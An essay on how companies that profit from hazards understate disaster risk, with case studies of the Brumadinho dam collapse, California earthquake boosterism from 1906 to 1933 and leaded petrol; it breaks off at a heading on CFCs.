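# How firms that profit from a hazard understate the risk of catastrophe

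## What it means for a firm to understate a disaster risk

A company that runs a dangerous operation usually knows more than anyone else about the danger, because it owns the measurements and employs the engineers. It also loses money if investors, regulators or neighbours become alarmed. Such companies, and promoters and newspapers that depended on the same trade, have often made a possible disaster seem less likely or less severe than it was.

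A recent example comes from Brumadinho, a town in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, where a dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and released about 12 million cubic metres of mining waste. The collapse killed 272 people, including two unborn children. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV Süd, a German certification company, had declared it stable. Mine owners in Brazil need such a declaration twice a year to keep a dam in operation, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams had stability certificates.

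In April 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale, alleging that the company had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards, had manipulated safety audits, and had meanwhile raised more than $1 billion in American debt markets. Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). A year later Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale said that it had neither admitted nor denied the settled claims, and that the SEC would not oppose its motion to dismiss every claim of fraudulent or reckless intent.

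TÜV Süd maintains that the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed. In December 2026, a Munich court was still hearing the company's engineers in a suit by 1,456 survivors and relatives, and it expected to rule in 2027. Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026) describes a criminal trial of both companies and 16 former executives, with sessions scheduled until May 2027. Almost eight years after the collapse, these courts have yet to decide what the people who gave the assurances believed. They may have lied, come to believe their own reassurance, or avoided finding out. The same question arises for every firm that profits from a hazard, including the companies now training the most capable AI models.

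A *catastrophic hazard* is a source of harm so large that the firm causing it could not pay for it, and so rare that few or no such losses are on record. The Brumadinho dam collapse does not quite qualify, because Vale, which owned the dam, survived, and another mining dam had already failed at Mariana, in the same state. A firm *understates* a risk when it presents the risk as smaller than its own evidence supports, or than its evidence would have supported had it looked. By this definition, a firm can understate the risk of a disaster that never happens. An honest low estimate does not become an understatement just because the disaster later occurs.

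### Five routes

The simplest way to understate a risk is *concealment*, where the firm knows of a danger and keeps the evidence from others. The SEC alleged that Vale withheld material information from its own safety auditors, according to a summary kept by NYU Law. An internal document proves concealment when it contradicts a later public statement by the firm.

A firm cannot hide a finding that is already public, but it can pay for research or publicity meant to make the finding look less settled than it is. This is called *manufactured doubt*, and the evidence for it is found in contracts and budgets. Funding alone does not prove it, since a firm that sincerely disagreed with a finding would also pay for studies. The evidence is stronger if the sponsor could block unwelcome results, or if its own scientists had privately accepted the finding it was paying others to dispute.

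*Motivated belief*, in which the speaker is sincere but his belief is distorted by what he stands to gain, is harder to show. Such beliefs can also spread through a whole organisation or industry, even when each member suffers from the others' denial, a result that the economist Roland Bénabou calls mutually assured delusion. Internal documents may contain nothing incriminating, so the better evidence is what people did with their own money and safety, such as whether they bought insurance, sold shares, or moved their families. At Brumadinho the mud crushed a Vale dining hall. If the managers had all expected a collapse, they are unlikely to have let their staff eat there. This is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the people who placed the dining hall may not have been the people who read the stability calculations.

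A firm can also understate a risk by declining to run a test or commission a study because the results could hurt it. This *information avoidance* leaves a gap in the files, but such gaps can also have innocent explanations. It is reasonable to infer avoidance when someone inside the firm proposed the study, it would have cost little compared with what was at stake, and the firm readily paid for comparable studies whose results could not hurt it.

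The last route, *selection*, can work without a single dishonest or biased person. Cautious firms spend more and turn work down, so they lose business to incautious ones, and the reassuring voices are the ones that remain. The same thing happens among advisers. Suppose that each auditor, judging honestly, has a 70% chance of refusing to certify a certain dam, and that the owner may ask five auditors in turn. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, about 17%, so the owner gets a sincere certificate 83% of the time. (This treats the five judgements as independent, which real auditors' judgements are not.)

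The SEC alleged that Vale deliberately removed auditors and firms that threatened its stability declarations. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the claimants in Munich cite internal messages from May 2018 in which TÜV Süd staff worried about losing Vale's contracts if they refused to certify. Detecting such selection requires looking beyond the firm that gave the assurance to those who lost the contract or left the trade.

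A company can understate a risk in several ways at once, and the allegations about Brumadinho involve at least two. Distinguishing between them still matters because they need different remedies. A duty to disclose documents works against concealment, but it does nothing about a study that nobody commissioned, and it may give the firm another reason not to commission one.

### Why rare disasters differ from ordinary product harms

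If a product harms its users often enough, someone can count the injuries. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the example of a contrast agent for medical imaging that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, a rate hospitals can estimate by keeping records. Under the proof-of-harm rule, a product counts as safe until someone has shown that it causes damage. Records can eventually provide that proof for a product like the contrast agent, but for a catastrophic hazard the proof would come only from the catastrophe itself.

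Records of rare events are also too short to give accurate probabilities. Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Five Neglects* that a century of data is not enough for a hurricane that occurs on average once in 50 years. If years are independent, roughly one century in eight would contain no such hurricane. Berger and colleagues call dangers that people have neither experienced nor thought much about "virgin risks", and argue that people tend to ignore the size of these risks' consequences.

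Kunreuther and Heal (2012), in *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, describe a decision rule in which people take no protective measures unless the probability of a loss exceeds some threshold of concern. They cite laboratory experiments in which many subjects offered nothing for insurance against a sufficiently unlikely loss. If the public behaves this way, a firm can end concern about a hazard by persuading people that the probability of disaster is below their threshold, without having to persuade them that it is zero.

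The timing of rewards also gives managers a reason to understate the risk. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, a manager who holds his post for ten years has about a 90% chance of leaving before it happens, having already booked the savings from skipped precautions. Kunreuther and Heal call the same attitude among elected officials "Not in My Term of Office". When a disaster does happen, most of the harm falls on other people. A firm that cannot be made to pay more than it owns has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

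A low estimate does not always result from a financial stake. After the first attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, American insurers went on covering terrorism in most commercial policies without charging for it, and the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers and their reinsurers over $35 billion. Insurers had a strong reason to get this risk right because their business is pricing risk. Competition may have played a part, since an insurer that charged for terrorism could have lost customers to one that did not. But people often neglect rare disasters even when they have no stake in doing so, so a low estimate from an interested party is, by itself, weak evidence that the interest produced it.

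### What a clean record proves

The most natural reassurance a firm can offer is that no disaster has happened so far. How much reassurance this record provides can be calculated.

If a plant has a constant yearly probability *p* of disaster and the years are independent, its chance of running for ten years without one is (1 − *p*)^10. This chance falls to 5%, the customary cut-off, when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten years without a disaster are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability of up to about 26%.

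For longer records, a shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They give it for *n* above 30, and it is visibly too rough when *n* is ten.

| Clean years | Exact 95% ceiling on the yearly probability | Rule of three |
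|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So it takes about three centuries of quiet to rule out a risk of 1% a year by this method alone.

The ceiling is only an upper bound, so a critic who says the plant had a 26% risk misuses the record about as badly as a firm that says it had none. Winkler and colleagues show how much the ceiling depends on the prior, which is the judgement about the probability that a Bayesian analyst starts from and revises as data come in. After ten trials without an event, the value that the probability has a 95% chance of lying below can be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%, depending only on which supposedly neutral prior the analyst picks. In their medical example, 167 patients had taken a new contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, but an analyst who starts from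 the known risk of the older agent gets 0.11%.

Knowledge from outside a firm's accident record, such as soil samples, near misses, or the fate of similar installations, settles whether the firm has understated the risk. Much of that knowledge comes from the firm itself, so it matters a great deal whether the firm gathers and shares it.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that the years are independent, and both assumptions can fail. The Brumadinho dam dated from 1976, and its roughly 42 years without a failure were consistent with a yearly probability of up to about 7%, even if the dam had not changed, which is an optimistic assumption for an ageing structure. On many earthquake faults, strain builds up between shocks, so the danger may be growing during a quiet period. The years are not independent if they share a hidden cause. Ten years without an unusual flood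 reveal little about a design flaw that only such a flood would expose, and combining the records of a hundred plants does not help if they all have the flaw. People nevertheless tend to worry less the longer a quiet period lasts, a tendency known as disaster myopia.

### Cases that are famous because disaster followed

Most of what we know about firms that downplayed a hazard comes from inquiries and lawsuits that followed disasters. Suppose 1,000 firms each have an alarming memo in their files and a 1% chance of catastrophe. About ten will suffer one. The memos have no predictive value in this example, because all 1,000 firms have them. But they will seem predictive to investigators, who find a memo at each of the ten firms and have no reason to look at the other 990.

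Alarm can also prove excessive. At Love Canal, in New York State, chemicals from a buried waste site seeped into homes in the 1970s. The federal government eventually relocated the residents and spent heavily to clean up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues (2010) found no conclusive evidence of lasting damage to the residents' health and judged that the money could have reduced risk far more elsewhere.

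Hindsight also distorts judgments about whether a risk justified a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to half an hour of testimony about a drawbridge. A winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so hiring him made sense if the yearly chance of such a flood exceeded 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, and 24% voted to hire the operator. The others heard practically the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 56.9% held the city liable for not having hired him. The judge warned about half of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference (56.0% against 57.7%).

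The subjects were students deciding alone, without a jury's deliberation or instructions on the burden of proof. Later research has repeatedly found the effect in negligence judgements, though Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes a review that calls it clear-cut only for students and people eligible for jury service. People also seem not to notice the effect. In the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, subjects were largely unaware of how knowing the outcome had affected their judgement.

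The experiment can't show that the planners were right and the jurors biased. Kamin and Rachlinski allow for the reverse error, a feeling that "what has not happened will not happen". Their script contains an example. The current dock inspector testifies that no boat has broken loose in winter during his ten years, and a retired inspector recalls four or five such cases in forty. These accounts are consistent, because at the rate the retired inspector recalls, such a stretch would occur between a quarter and a third of the time. A listener who was reassured by the ten years without a loose boat was underestimating the danger before any flood had occurred.

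This suggests judging real firms by documents written before the disaster, and asking how many similar warnings they received about things that never happened. It also helps to know what well-informed people without the same stake thought at the time. TÜV Süd makes this kind of argument when it points out that Brazilian authorities inspected the dam two months before the collapse and raised no safety concerns.

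The historical cases that follow, from California's earthquakes to the Fukushima nuclear plant, come from this lopsided sample. Each was chosen because its documents show one mechanism unusually clearly, so the cases are not typical. They can establish that a mechanism exists and how it works step by step, and a single good case refutes the claim that a firm with so much to lose would never understate a danger. But they cannot establish what share of reassuring firms turned out to be wrong, or whether a particular firm giving reassurance today is wrong. Experiments can isolate the effect of a stake by assigning it at random, but the stakes are much smaller. The catastrophes that people fear from advanced AI have not happened, so hindsight cannot bias how we read its developers' warnings and assurances, but there is also no outcome to check them against.

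## California's promoters and the earthquake danger, 1906 to 1933

Early on 18 April 1906, a magnitude 7.9 earthquake shook San Francisco. It broke the water mains and started fires that burned for three days and destroyed the business district. More than half of the city's 400,000 residents lost their homes. The California Geological Survey estimates the damage at about $525 million in 1906 dollars.

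The city's businesses now had to persuade investors and settlers to come back, and a fire was much easier to explain to them than an earthquake. Any city can burn, and Chicago had rebuilt quickly after its great fire in 1871. According to the Cypress Lawn Heritage Foundation, a cemetery foundation that has put up a memorial to the victims, financial institutions would invest in a city that had suffered a fire, but an earthquake made them wonder whether it would happen again.

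### The railroad's campaign

The Southern Pacific railroad, the strongest political power in California, had more to lose than most because it owned a great deal of land there and hauled the state's freight. Its general passenger agent, James Horsburgh Jr., also ran *Sunset*, a monthly magazine the railroad published to promote California.

After the disaster Horsburgh advised the Chamber of Commerce in Stockton, an inland city, on publicity. The chamber quoted his letter in a circular, which survives as the Museum of the City of San Francisco's *Eastern Lecturers Will Be Set Straight in the Matter*. "We do not believe in advertising the earthquake," Horsburgh wrote, and he called the fire "the real calamity". He expected many people to tour the country lecturing on the disaster, and he wanted the chamber to persuade them to spend at least the second half of each lecture on the recovery.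 He thought this would work better than sending out the chamber's own lecturers, because audiences might see them as "glossers over of the real facts". He wanted press releases to describe the earthquake accurately but "without any undue prominence", and to stress that it had affected only a small part of the state.

Much of this was ordinary salesmanship, and some of it was fair. But Horsburgh also suggested telling people that no city in the temperate zone had ever suffered seriously from earthquakes twice. San Francisco itself was a counterexample. In October 1868 an earthquake on a fault across the bay had killed 30 people and damaged the city, and residents in their mid-forties could have remembered it. Horsburgh may have believed what he wrote, but he still understated the risk, because he could have checked the claim with older colleagues.

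The Stockton chamber did as Horsburgh suggested. When two lecturers, one in Michigan and one in Kansas, asked it for coloured slides, it wrote back that the disaster was "chiefly due to fire and not to earthquake". It also gave his letter to the local newspapers. The chamber's members would hardly have made the instructions public if they had thought they were running a fraud. They probably believed they were correcting eastern exaggeration, and some eastern reports were exaggerated.

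The railroad's publicity department also wrote hundreds of articles for papers elsewhere. One ran in a Buffalo guide in August 1906, and the Museum of the City of San Francisco now publishes it as *San Francisco Imperishable*. The article opens with the 2,831 acres that burned and concedes that the earthquake broke the city's water pipelines, but places the strongest shaking in the hills and marshes to the south. It says the fire "began" among closely built wooden houses, but not what started it. The museum describes *Sunset* articles from this period as similar and warns historians not to rely on them.

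### Counting the dead

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors soon fixed the number of dead at 478. It gave no list of victims and did not revise the figure when workers clearing the ruins found more bodies. In 1964 Gladys Hansen, a librarian at the San Francisco Public Library, began to compile a list of the dead. She read the newspapers from the day of the earthquake to May 1907 and searched city directories and church records. A retired registrar of voters helped her with the files of the coroner and the health department, and she asked the public for information about relatives who had disappeared. At the centenary in 2006 the supervisors adopted 3,000 as the official number. Hansen and her son thought further research might double it.

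The gap between 478 and 3,000 does not prove that anyone lied in 1906. The fire had consumed many bodies, and a search through decades of family inquiries will find deaths that no official could have counted that spring, though it could also count a few people who had only moved away. By 1909 the State Board of Health had reported 709 deaths, possibly including victims outside the city, so the supervisors did not control every official number. But they had an obvious reason to keep the low count, and they did not revise it as the bodies turned up.

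The missing records are even harder to interpret. The mayor appointed a committee to write a history of the disaster, and it gathered a mass of material but published no report. Almost all of that material has since vanished. Some people suspect the railroad, and others think a fire in Berkeley in 1923 destroyed the papers. Omissions can also have ordinary causes. The State Mining Bureau, which had its offices in San Francisco, did not mention the earthquake in its annual report for 1906, but the bureau dealt with minerals and had spent what little money it had for field work on repairing its own earthquake damage.

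### Gilbert's accusation and his arithmetic

Geologists' writings from the time provide better evidence of suppression. Grove Karl Gilbert, a former chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, was in Berkeley when the earthquake struck and helped to investigate it. In a presidential address to American geographers on 1 January 1909, published as *Earthquake Forecasts*, Gilbert (1909) accused Californians of "a policy of concealment" and of "assumed indifference" to earthquakes, a phrase he took from an article of the 1860s. He said they did this because they feared that if California had a reputation for unstable ground, "the flow of immigration will be checked, capital will go elsewhere", and business would suffer.

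Gilbert wrote that businessmen had discouraged the founding of a seismological society because they feared the publicity it would bring. During the aftershocks, he reported, San Francisco's daily papers regularly printed telegraphed reports of small tremors in the eastern states but left out stronger ones in their own city. One resident soberly assured him that most of the shocks were dynamite explosions. Gilbert also reported that the same commercial fear had led to the suppression of a scientific report on the 1868 earthquake. His source for this was a passage in the state commission's study of the 1906 disaster.

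Gilbert then calculated what an insurer would have to charge to cover the risk of death by earthquake, before costs and profit. He counted 785 earthquake deaths in California since 1800 and added up the state's population year by year, which gave about 51.5 million person-years. At that rate, $1,000 of cover would cost a cent and a half a year. The risk was a tenth of that from measles, so an honest account of the danger to life would have reassured a nervous settler.

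The danger to buildings was about 500 times as large. Gilbert estimated that earthquakes had done $159 million of damage since 1800. He put the value of buildings over the same period at $22 billion, again adding up the value for each year. That is $7.23 a year for every $1,000 insured, nearly twice the fire risk for the United States as a whole.

That result depends heavily on whether the burned part of San Francisco counts as earthquake damage. Gilbert counted it because the earthquake had caused the fire, and the burned area made up $117 million of his total. Without that $117 million, the premium falls to about $1.90, or roughly half the national fire risk. Leaving it all out removes too much, since the shaking had already damaged some of the buildings that burned. Still, calling the disaster a fire, as Horsburgh wanted lecturers to do, could cut the apparent danger to roughly a quarter.

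Gilbert admitted that he would have calculated a much lower figure just before 1906 (about a dollar, on his own numbers). He kept the higher estimate because earlier shocks of similar strength had hit almost empty country. One of them levelled the village of Lone Pine in 1872 and killed a tenth of its people.

In *Earthquakes and Structural Engineering* (1913), the Stanford geologist John Casper Branner recalled a "deliberate suppression of news about earthquakes". When he and a few other geologists tried to collect information about the 1906 disaster, people urged them "over and over again" not to gather any, and above all not to publish it. He did not doubt that these people meant well.

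Branner wrote because an engineer planning reservoir dams in two states had asked the Seismological Society of America how often earthquakes occurred there, and the society could not tell him. Branner attributed this partly to commercial pressure, but also to the federal government's lack of interest and westerners' habit of ignoring small shocks. Here concealment had turned into information avoidance, because hardly anyone had made records that could be hidden.

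### Los Angeles and the ten-year forecast

In June 1925 an earthquake badly damaged Santa Barbara, up the coast from the fast-growing oil town of Los Angeles. Bailey Willis, an emeritus professor of geology at Stanford, was there when it struck, and he began a campaign to make Californians take the danger seriously. In 1926 he announced that a great earthquake would probably hit southern California within three to ten years. He based this forecast on early survey measurements. The seismologist Susan Hough argues in *Five Tips for Better Science Communication* (2020) that he should have known these were highly uncertain.

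Property owners were already paying more for insurance. Between 1925 and 1928, earthquake insurance rates rose by more than 300% for the best-built structures and by 1,347% for the weakest class, according to a July 1928 report by Allan Sedgwick, a geology professor at the University of Southern California (summarised in Spitzzeri, 2019, *Shake, Rattle and Roll*). The Santa Barbara earthquake may have contributed more to the increase than Willis's forecast did, but the forecast was easier to attack.

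Sedgwick thought the premiums were out of proportion to the losses. In 1927 insurers collected almost $3 million for earthquake cover in California and paid out about $360,000, but one quiet year is weak evidence about such a rare danger. The average price was $5 for every $1,000 of cover, less than the $7.23 that Gilbert had calculated in 1909. The comparison is rough because the policies had large deductibles and owners may have insured their sturdier buildings, but it suggests that the insurers were not obviously overcharging.

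The owners found the expert they wanted in Robert T. Hill, a distinguished geologist who had worked at the US Geological Survey at the same time as Willis. In August 1927 Hill told the Building Owners' and Managers' Association, whose members were protesting the new rates, that there was "not a thread of evidence" for predicting an earthquake in the district. 1947project's *Where Will You Be on March 10, 1933?*, a post on a local history blog, is about the speech.

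That December a director of the association invited the city's business and financial leaders to a hotel to hear Hill again. 1947project's *Whew, THAT’S a Relief!* recounts that Hill told them no other part of the country enjoyed "greater freedom from major earthquake perils". Ralph Arnold, a geologist who had grown rich in the oil industry, added that they did not need any earthquake insurance. Within months the Southern California Academy of Sciences published Hill's book, *Southern California geology and Los Angeles earthquakes* (1928), so a view that the landlords had promoted reached readers under the name of a scientific society.

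In an interview about her book on the dispute (Tripathy-Lang, 2020, *The Great Quake Debate*), Hough describes two older accounts of Hill's role. One held that the business community controlled him, and the other that local boosters set him up. She found a more complicated story in the archives. Hill was right to reject the forecast, and both men wanted safer buildings. But Hill also played down the hazard, partly because he misjudged how violently a moderately large earthquake can shake the ground, and Hough thinks he should have known that the data did not support him.

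According to *The Los Angeles earthquakes of July, 1920*, southern California had more than a hundred shocks between February and September 1920, some of them from faults inside Los Angeles. Gilbert had placed southern California in the country's one well-known district of repeated destructive earthquakes. Even Sedgwick, who called Los Angeles an area of "relatively low seismicity", traced several faults through the area and warned that major shocks might recur.

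Geologists honestly disagreed, so the association could choose the one whose opinion suited the owners and give him an audience, without having to corrupt anyone.

Willis had made the promoters' task easier by claiming both that Los Angeles was in danger and that the disaster would come within ten years. The second claim was much weaker. Once new results from the US Coast and Geodetic Survey contradicted the ground movements he had relied on, Hill could refute the date, and listeners with buildings to insure could take this as refuting the danger too. Gilbert had kept the two questions apart in 1909. He argued that geologists could already say a good deal about where earthquakes would strike, but that predicting when belonged to "the indefinite future". He also thought that the place mattered more, because a house built to withstand an earthquake protects the people in it whatever the date.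 If Willis had claimed only that Los Angeles was in danger, the promoters would have had to explain away the great southern California earthquakes of 1812 and 1857. In *1920s prediction reveals some pitfalls of earthquake forecasting* (1997), the historian Carl-Henry Geschwind used the episode as a warning about prediction.

On 10 March 1933 an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 struck near Long Beach, just south of Los Angeles. It killed more than a hundred people, devastated Compton, a town on deep, loose sediment, and wrecked many schools, which the children had already left for the day. Many people thought the earthquake vindicated Willis because it fell within his ten years, but Hough points out that it was far smaller than the one Willis had predicted. The match in timing could easily have been chance. By Gilbert's count, destructive shocks had hit somewhere in the wider California district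 about once every nine years, so a seven-year window would contain one slightly more often than not. The earthquake counted more against Hill, who had underrated the violence of just this sort of moderately large shock.

A month later California passed the Field Act, which required the state to approve the design of public schools and supervise their construction. In June the Joint Technical Committee on Earthquake Protection, led by the physicist Robert Millikan, hoped that people would not forget this earthquake as they had forgotten the lessons of earlier ones. Technical and civic organisations had asked for the committee to be formed, according to Millikan, Martel and colleagues in *Long Beach Earthquake and Protection Against Future Earthquakes*. The civic establishment could support safety measures once the danger was impossible to overlook.

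### Why the newspapers joined in

A city newspaper profits from its city's growth. New residents buy copies, and shops and land companies that hope to sell to them buy advertisements. A paper that frightens settlers away loses sales and advertising, even if no advertiser complains. Some newspaper owners also had land to sell. Harry Chandler, who published the *Los Angeles Times* in the 1920s, was one of southern California's biggest property developers.

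Papers in the East had no such stake, and they sold more copies when they made the earthquake sound worse. The railroad's complaint about "sensation makers" was self-serving, but it was right about this incentive. Readers therefore got too much alarm from Eastern papers and too little from those in California.

Gilbert observed that San Francisco's daily newspapers reported weak tremors in the East but omitted stronger ones in their own city, so their editors can't have thought earthquakes too dull to print. They may have left out the local shocks simply because San Franciscans had already felt them. Branner noticed that people would mention a tremor in conversation and then carry on as before. But this doesn't explain why people told geologists not to publish.

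Loyalty to the city probably mattered as much as money. Time magazine, reporting on the Willis affair, observed that people in California avoided the subject of earthquakes "in polite conversation", and that Los Angeles was bound to react when the warning came from a San Francisco man. An editor who shared these feelings could leave out news of an earthquake without considering advertisers. The surviving newspapers rarely show which motive led to an omission.

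### Denial and preparation

Several historians have concluded that California's businessmen and officials organised the denial of earthquake danger. Gladys Hansen and Emmet Condon, a former San Francisco fire chief, argued in *Denial of Disaster* (1989) that these businessmen and officials hid the death toll and the damage from shaking. Ted Steinberg, in *Acts of God* (2000), wrote of a "seismic denial" that served property interests and left people in dangerous buildings. Joanna Dyl's *Seismic City* (reviewed by 48 Hills in *The hidden political history of SF’s 1906 earthquake and fire*) describes a wider "culture of denial" that existed before 1906, in which San Franciscans trusted modern construction to protect them and ignored experts who knew better.

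The architectural historian Stephen Tobriner, however, argued in *Bracing for Disaster* (2006) that San Francisco's engineers and builders had worked on earthquake-resistant design since the 1860s and had the danger in mind when they rebuilt. The public record also counts against a complete cover-up, since the state appointed a commission to investigate the earthquake and the Carnegie Institution published its report in 1908.

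These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the publicity and the engineering had different audiences. Horsburgh was writing for distant lecturers and newspaper readers who might invest in California or move there. The engineers were advising people who were about to put up a building and would own it during the next earthquake. Tobriner's evidence is a good answer to the claim that Californians had convinced themselves there was no danger, since people do not pay for bracing against something they think will never happen. It is a weaker defense of the publicity, because if a company strengthened its own offices while telling investors that the earthquake hardly mattered, the strengthening would suggest that it knew the danger was greater than it said. Showing this would require matching particular buildings to particular promoters, and Horsburgh was a passenger agent who may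 never have discussed the matter with an engineer.

In 1909 Gilbert granted that the wish to ignore earthquakes had "not altogether prevented" the disaster from improving building rules and practice. But he had little doubt that this wish had also encouraged unwise construction in San Francisco and elsewhere in the danger zone. The ruined schools of 1933 support his second point. No state law had yet required school builders to apply whatever San Francisco's engineers had learned.

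## Leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels, and the demand for proof of harm

California's promoters had to play down earthquakes that everyone there had felt. The maker of a new chemical has an easier task, because at first there is no damage to explain away. It can ask to keep selling until someone shows that the product causes harm. The makers of leaded petrol, the refrigerant gases known as CFCs, and fossil fuels all relied on some version of this proof-of-harm rule.

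These industries had people and companies in common. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound improved petrol, and he led the team that developed CFCs a few years later. The chemical company DuPont manufactured both the lead compound and CFCs. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which helped bring leaded petrol to market, later renamed itself Exxon.

### Leaded petrol

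Midgley's compound, tetraethyl lead, prevents "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell it. The pure liquid passes through the skin, and a worker can absorb a fatal dose within days. In October 1924 five men died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and dozens more went to hospital, many of them hallucinating. Other workers had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. Workers called one plant the House of Butterflies because poisoned men tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms. A Standard Oil spokesman claimed not to know what had happened and told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest".

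Nobody could hide these deaths for long, and better ventilation and handling could prevent most of them. It was much harder to tell whether exhaust from millions of cars would slowly poison people who never went near a factory.

The Surgeon General, head of the US public health service, called a conference on the safety of leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". According to the European Environment Agency, America and Europe phased it out 50 to 70 years after this warning.

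Robert Kehoe, a young physician who studied lead for the industry, promised that the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. But he did not think they should give up such a useful product because of mere opinions. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces the lead industry's system of voluntary self-regulation to this position.

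Kehoe's own data came from comparing workers who handled the compound with workers in the same plant who did not. If the plant's air and dust contained lead, the comparison would make the men who handled lead look normal.

After the conference, the Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven experts and asked for a statement on the health hazard by 1 January if possible. Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926) delivered their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* on 17 January. They had examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no definite case of poisoning from leaded petrol. They saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic diseases that were harder to recognise, and urged the government to keep investigating as use spread. Sales resumed, and the government did little further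 investigation.

Instead, Ethyl, DuPont and others in the industry paid for research at a University of Cincinnati laboratory directed by Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director. According to letters described in Nedrelow's *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*, he was involved with the Lead Industries Association too. For about forty years, his laboratory produced most of what was known about lead in apparently healthy people. Kehoe taught that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body excreted about as much as it took in, and that lead harmed nobody below a threshold well above ordinary levels.

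The challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had calculated the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. To do this he had to learn to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about a hundred times as much lead as people had before they began to smelt it. He argued that the levels Kehoe called natural were merely typical. They were also about a third of the level doctors accepted as poisonous, which is a small margin of safety for a whole population.

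Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publication because he expected it to expose Patterson's faults. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no evidence" that leaded petrol had "introduced a danger in the field of public health" (reprinted by the Cry Wolf Project). In *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment*, Kehoe set out to document how much leaded petrol added to the lead in Americans' surroundings. He signed it as an emeritus professor of the university.

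He may well have believed all of it. He had published his measurements for decades, and if he thought his evidence was overwhelming, he had little reason to fear a critic's paper. This looks more like motivated belief than concealment, though the companies that paid him had good reason to let him go on believing it.

The American phase-out began for a different reason. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted to their 1975 models to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in petrol fell by roughly half, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Some of the best evidence of leaded petrol's effect on the public therefore came from reducing its use. Environmental Health News dates the full American ban to 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021.

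### Why the rule favours the seller

Under the proof-of-harm rule, a firm can keep selling its product until someone proves it harmful, so the firm gains from delay even if it expects to lose the argument eventually. Kehoe's promise to stop cost Ethyl nothing unless someone produced the evidence.

If a product takes twenty years to make people visibly ill, even an honest study will find no harm for most of that time, and the clean record will seem to confirm that the product is safe. Meanwhile the product spreads, and after a few decades researchers may have no unexposed people left for comparison. Patterson had to work out natural lead levels from geochemistry because everyone around him was already contaminated.

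Rare harms are just as easy to miss. If leaded petrol had seriously harmed one person in 1,000, a study of 252 men would have had a 78% chance of including no victims, even if all the men had been fully exposed. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 252 people is compatible with a harm that affects up to about 1.2% of people. In 1925, 1.2% of the US population was almost 1.4 million people.

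A seller that funds the research on its own product can understate the harm without falsifying anything. It can study healthy adult men and leave out children, who are more sensitive to lead. It can also choose the comparison group and the level that counts as harmful. Sponsorship can affect the findings too. If nobody else is studying the question, "there is no evidence of harm" may only mean that the seller hasn't looked in the right place.

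There is still a serious case for demanding proof of harm. Nobody can prove that a substance is harmless at any dose and over any period, so a society that demanded such proof would have to do without many useful things, including some that save lives. CFCs replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill people when they leaked.

The rule works tolerably well when harm appears quickly and stops when sales stop, and when someone other than the seller is looking for it. The 1926 committee's main recommendation was that someone other than the seller should look, which was more sensible than what followed. Presuming that lead was safe was less sensible, because doctors had known for centuries that it was a poison. An analyst who started from that knowledge would have wanted much more evidence than 252 healthy men before changing his mind.

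### CFCs and DuPont's promise

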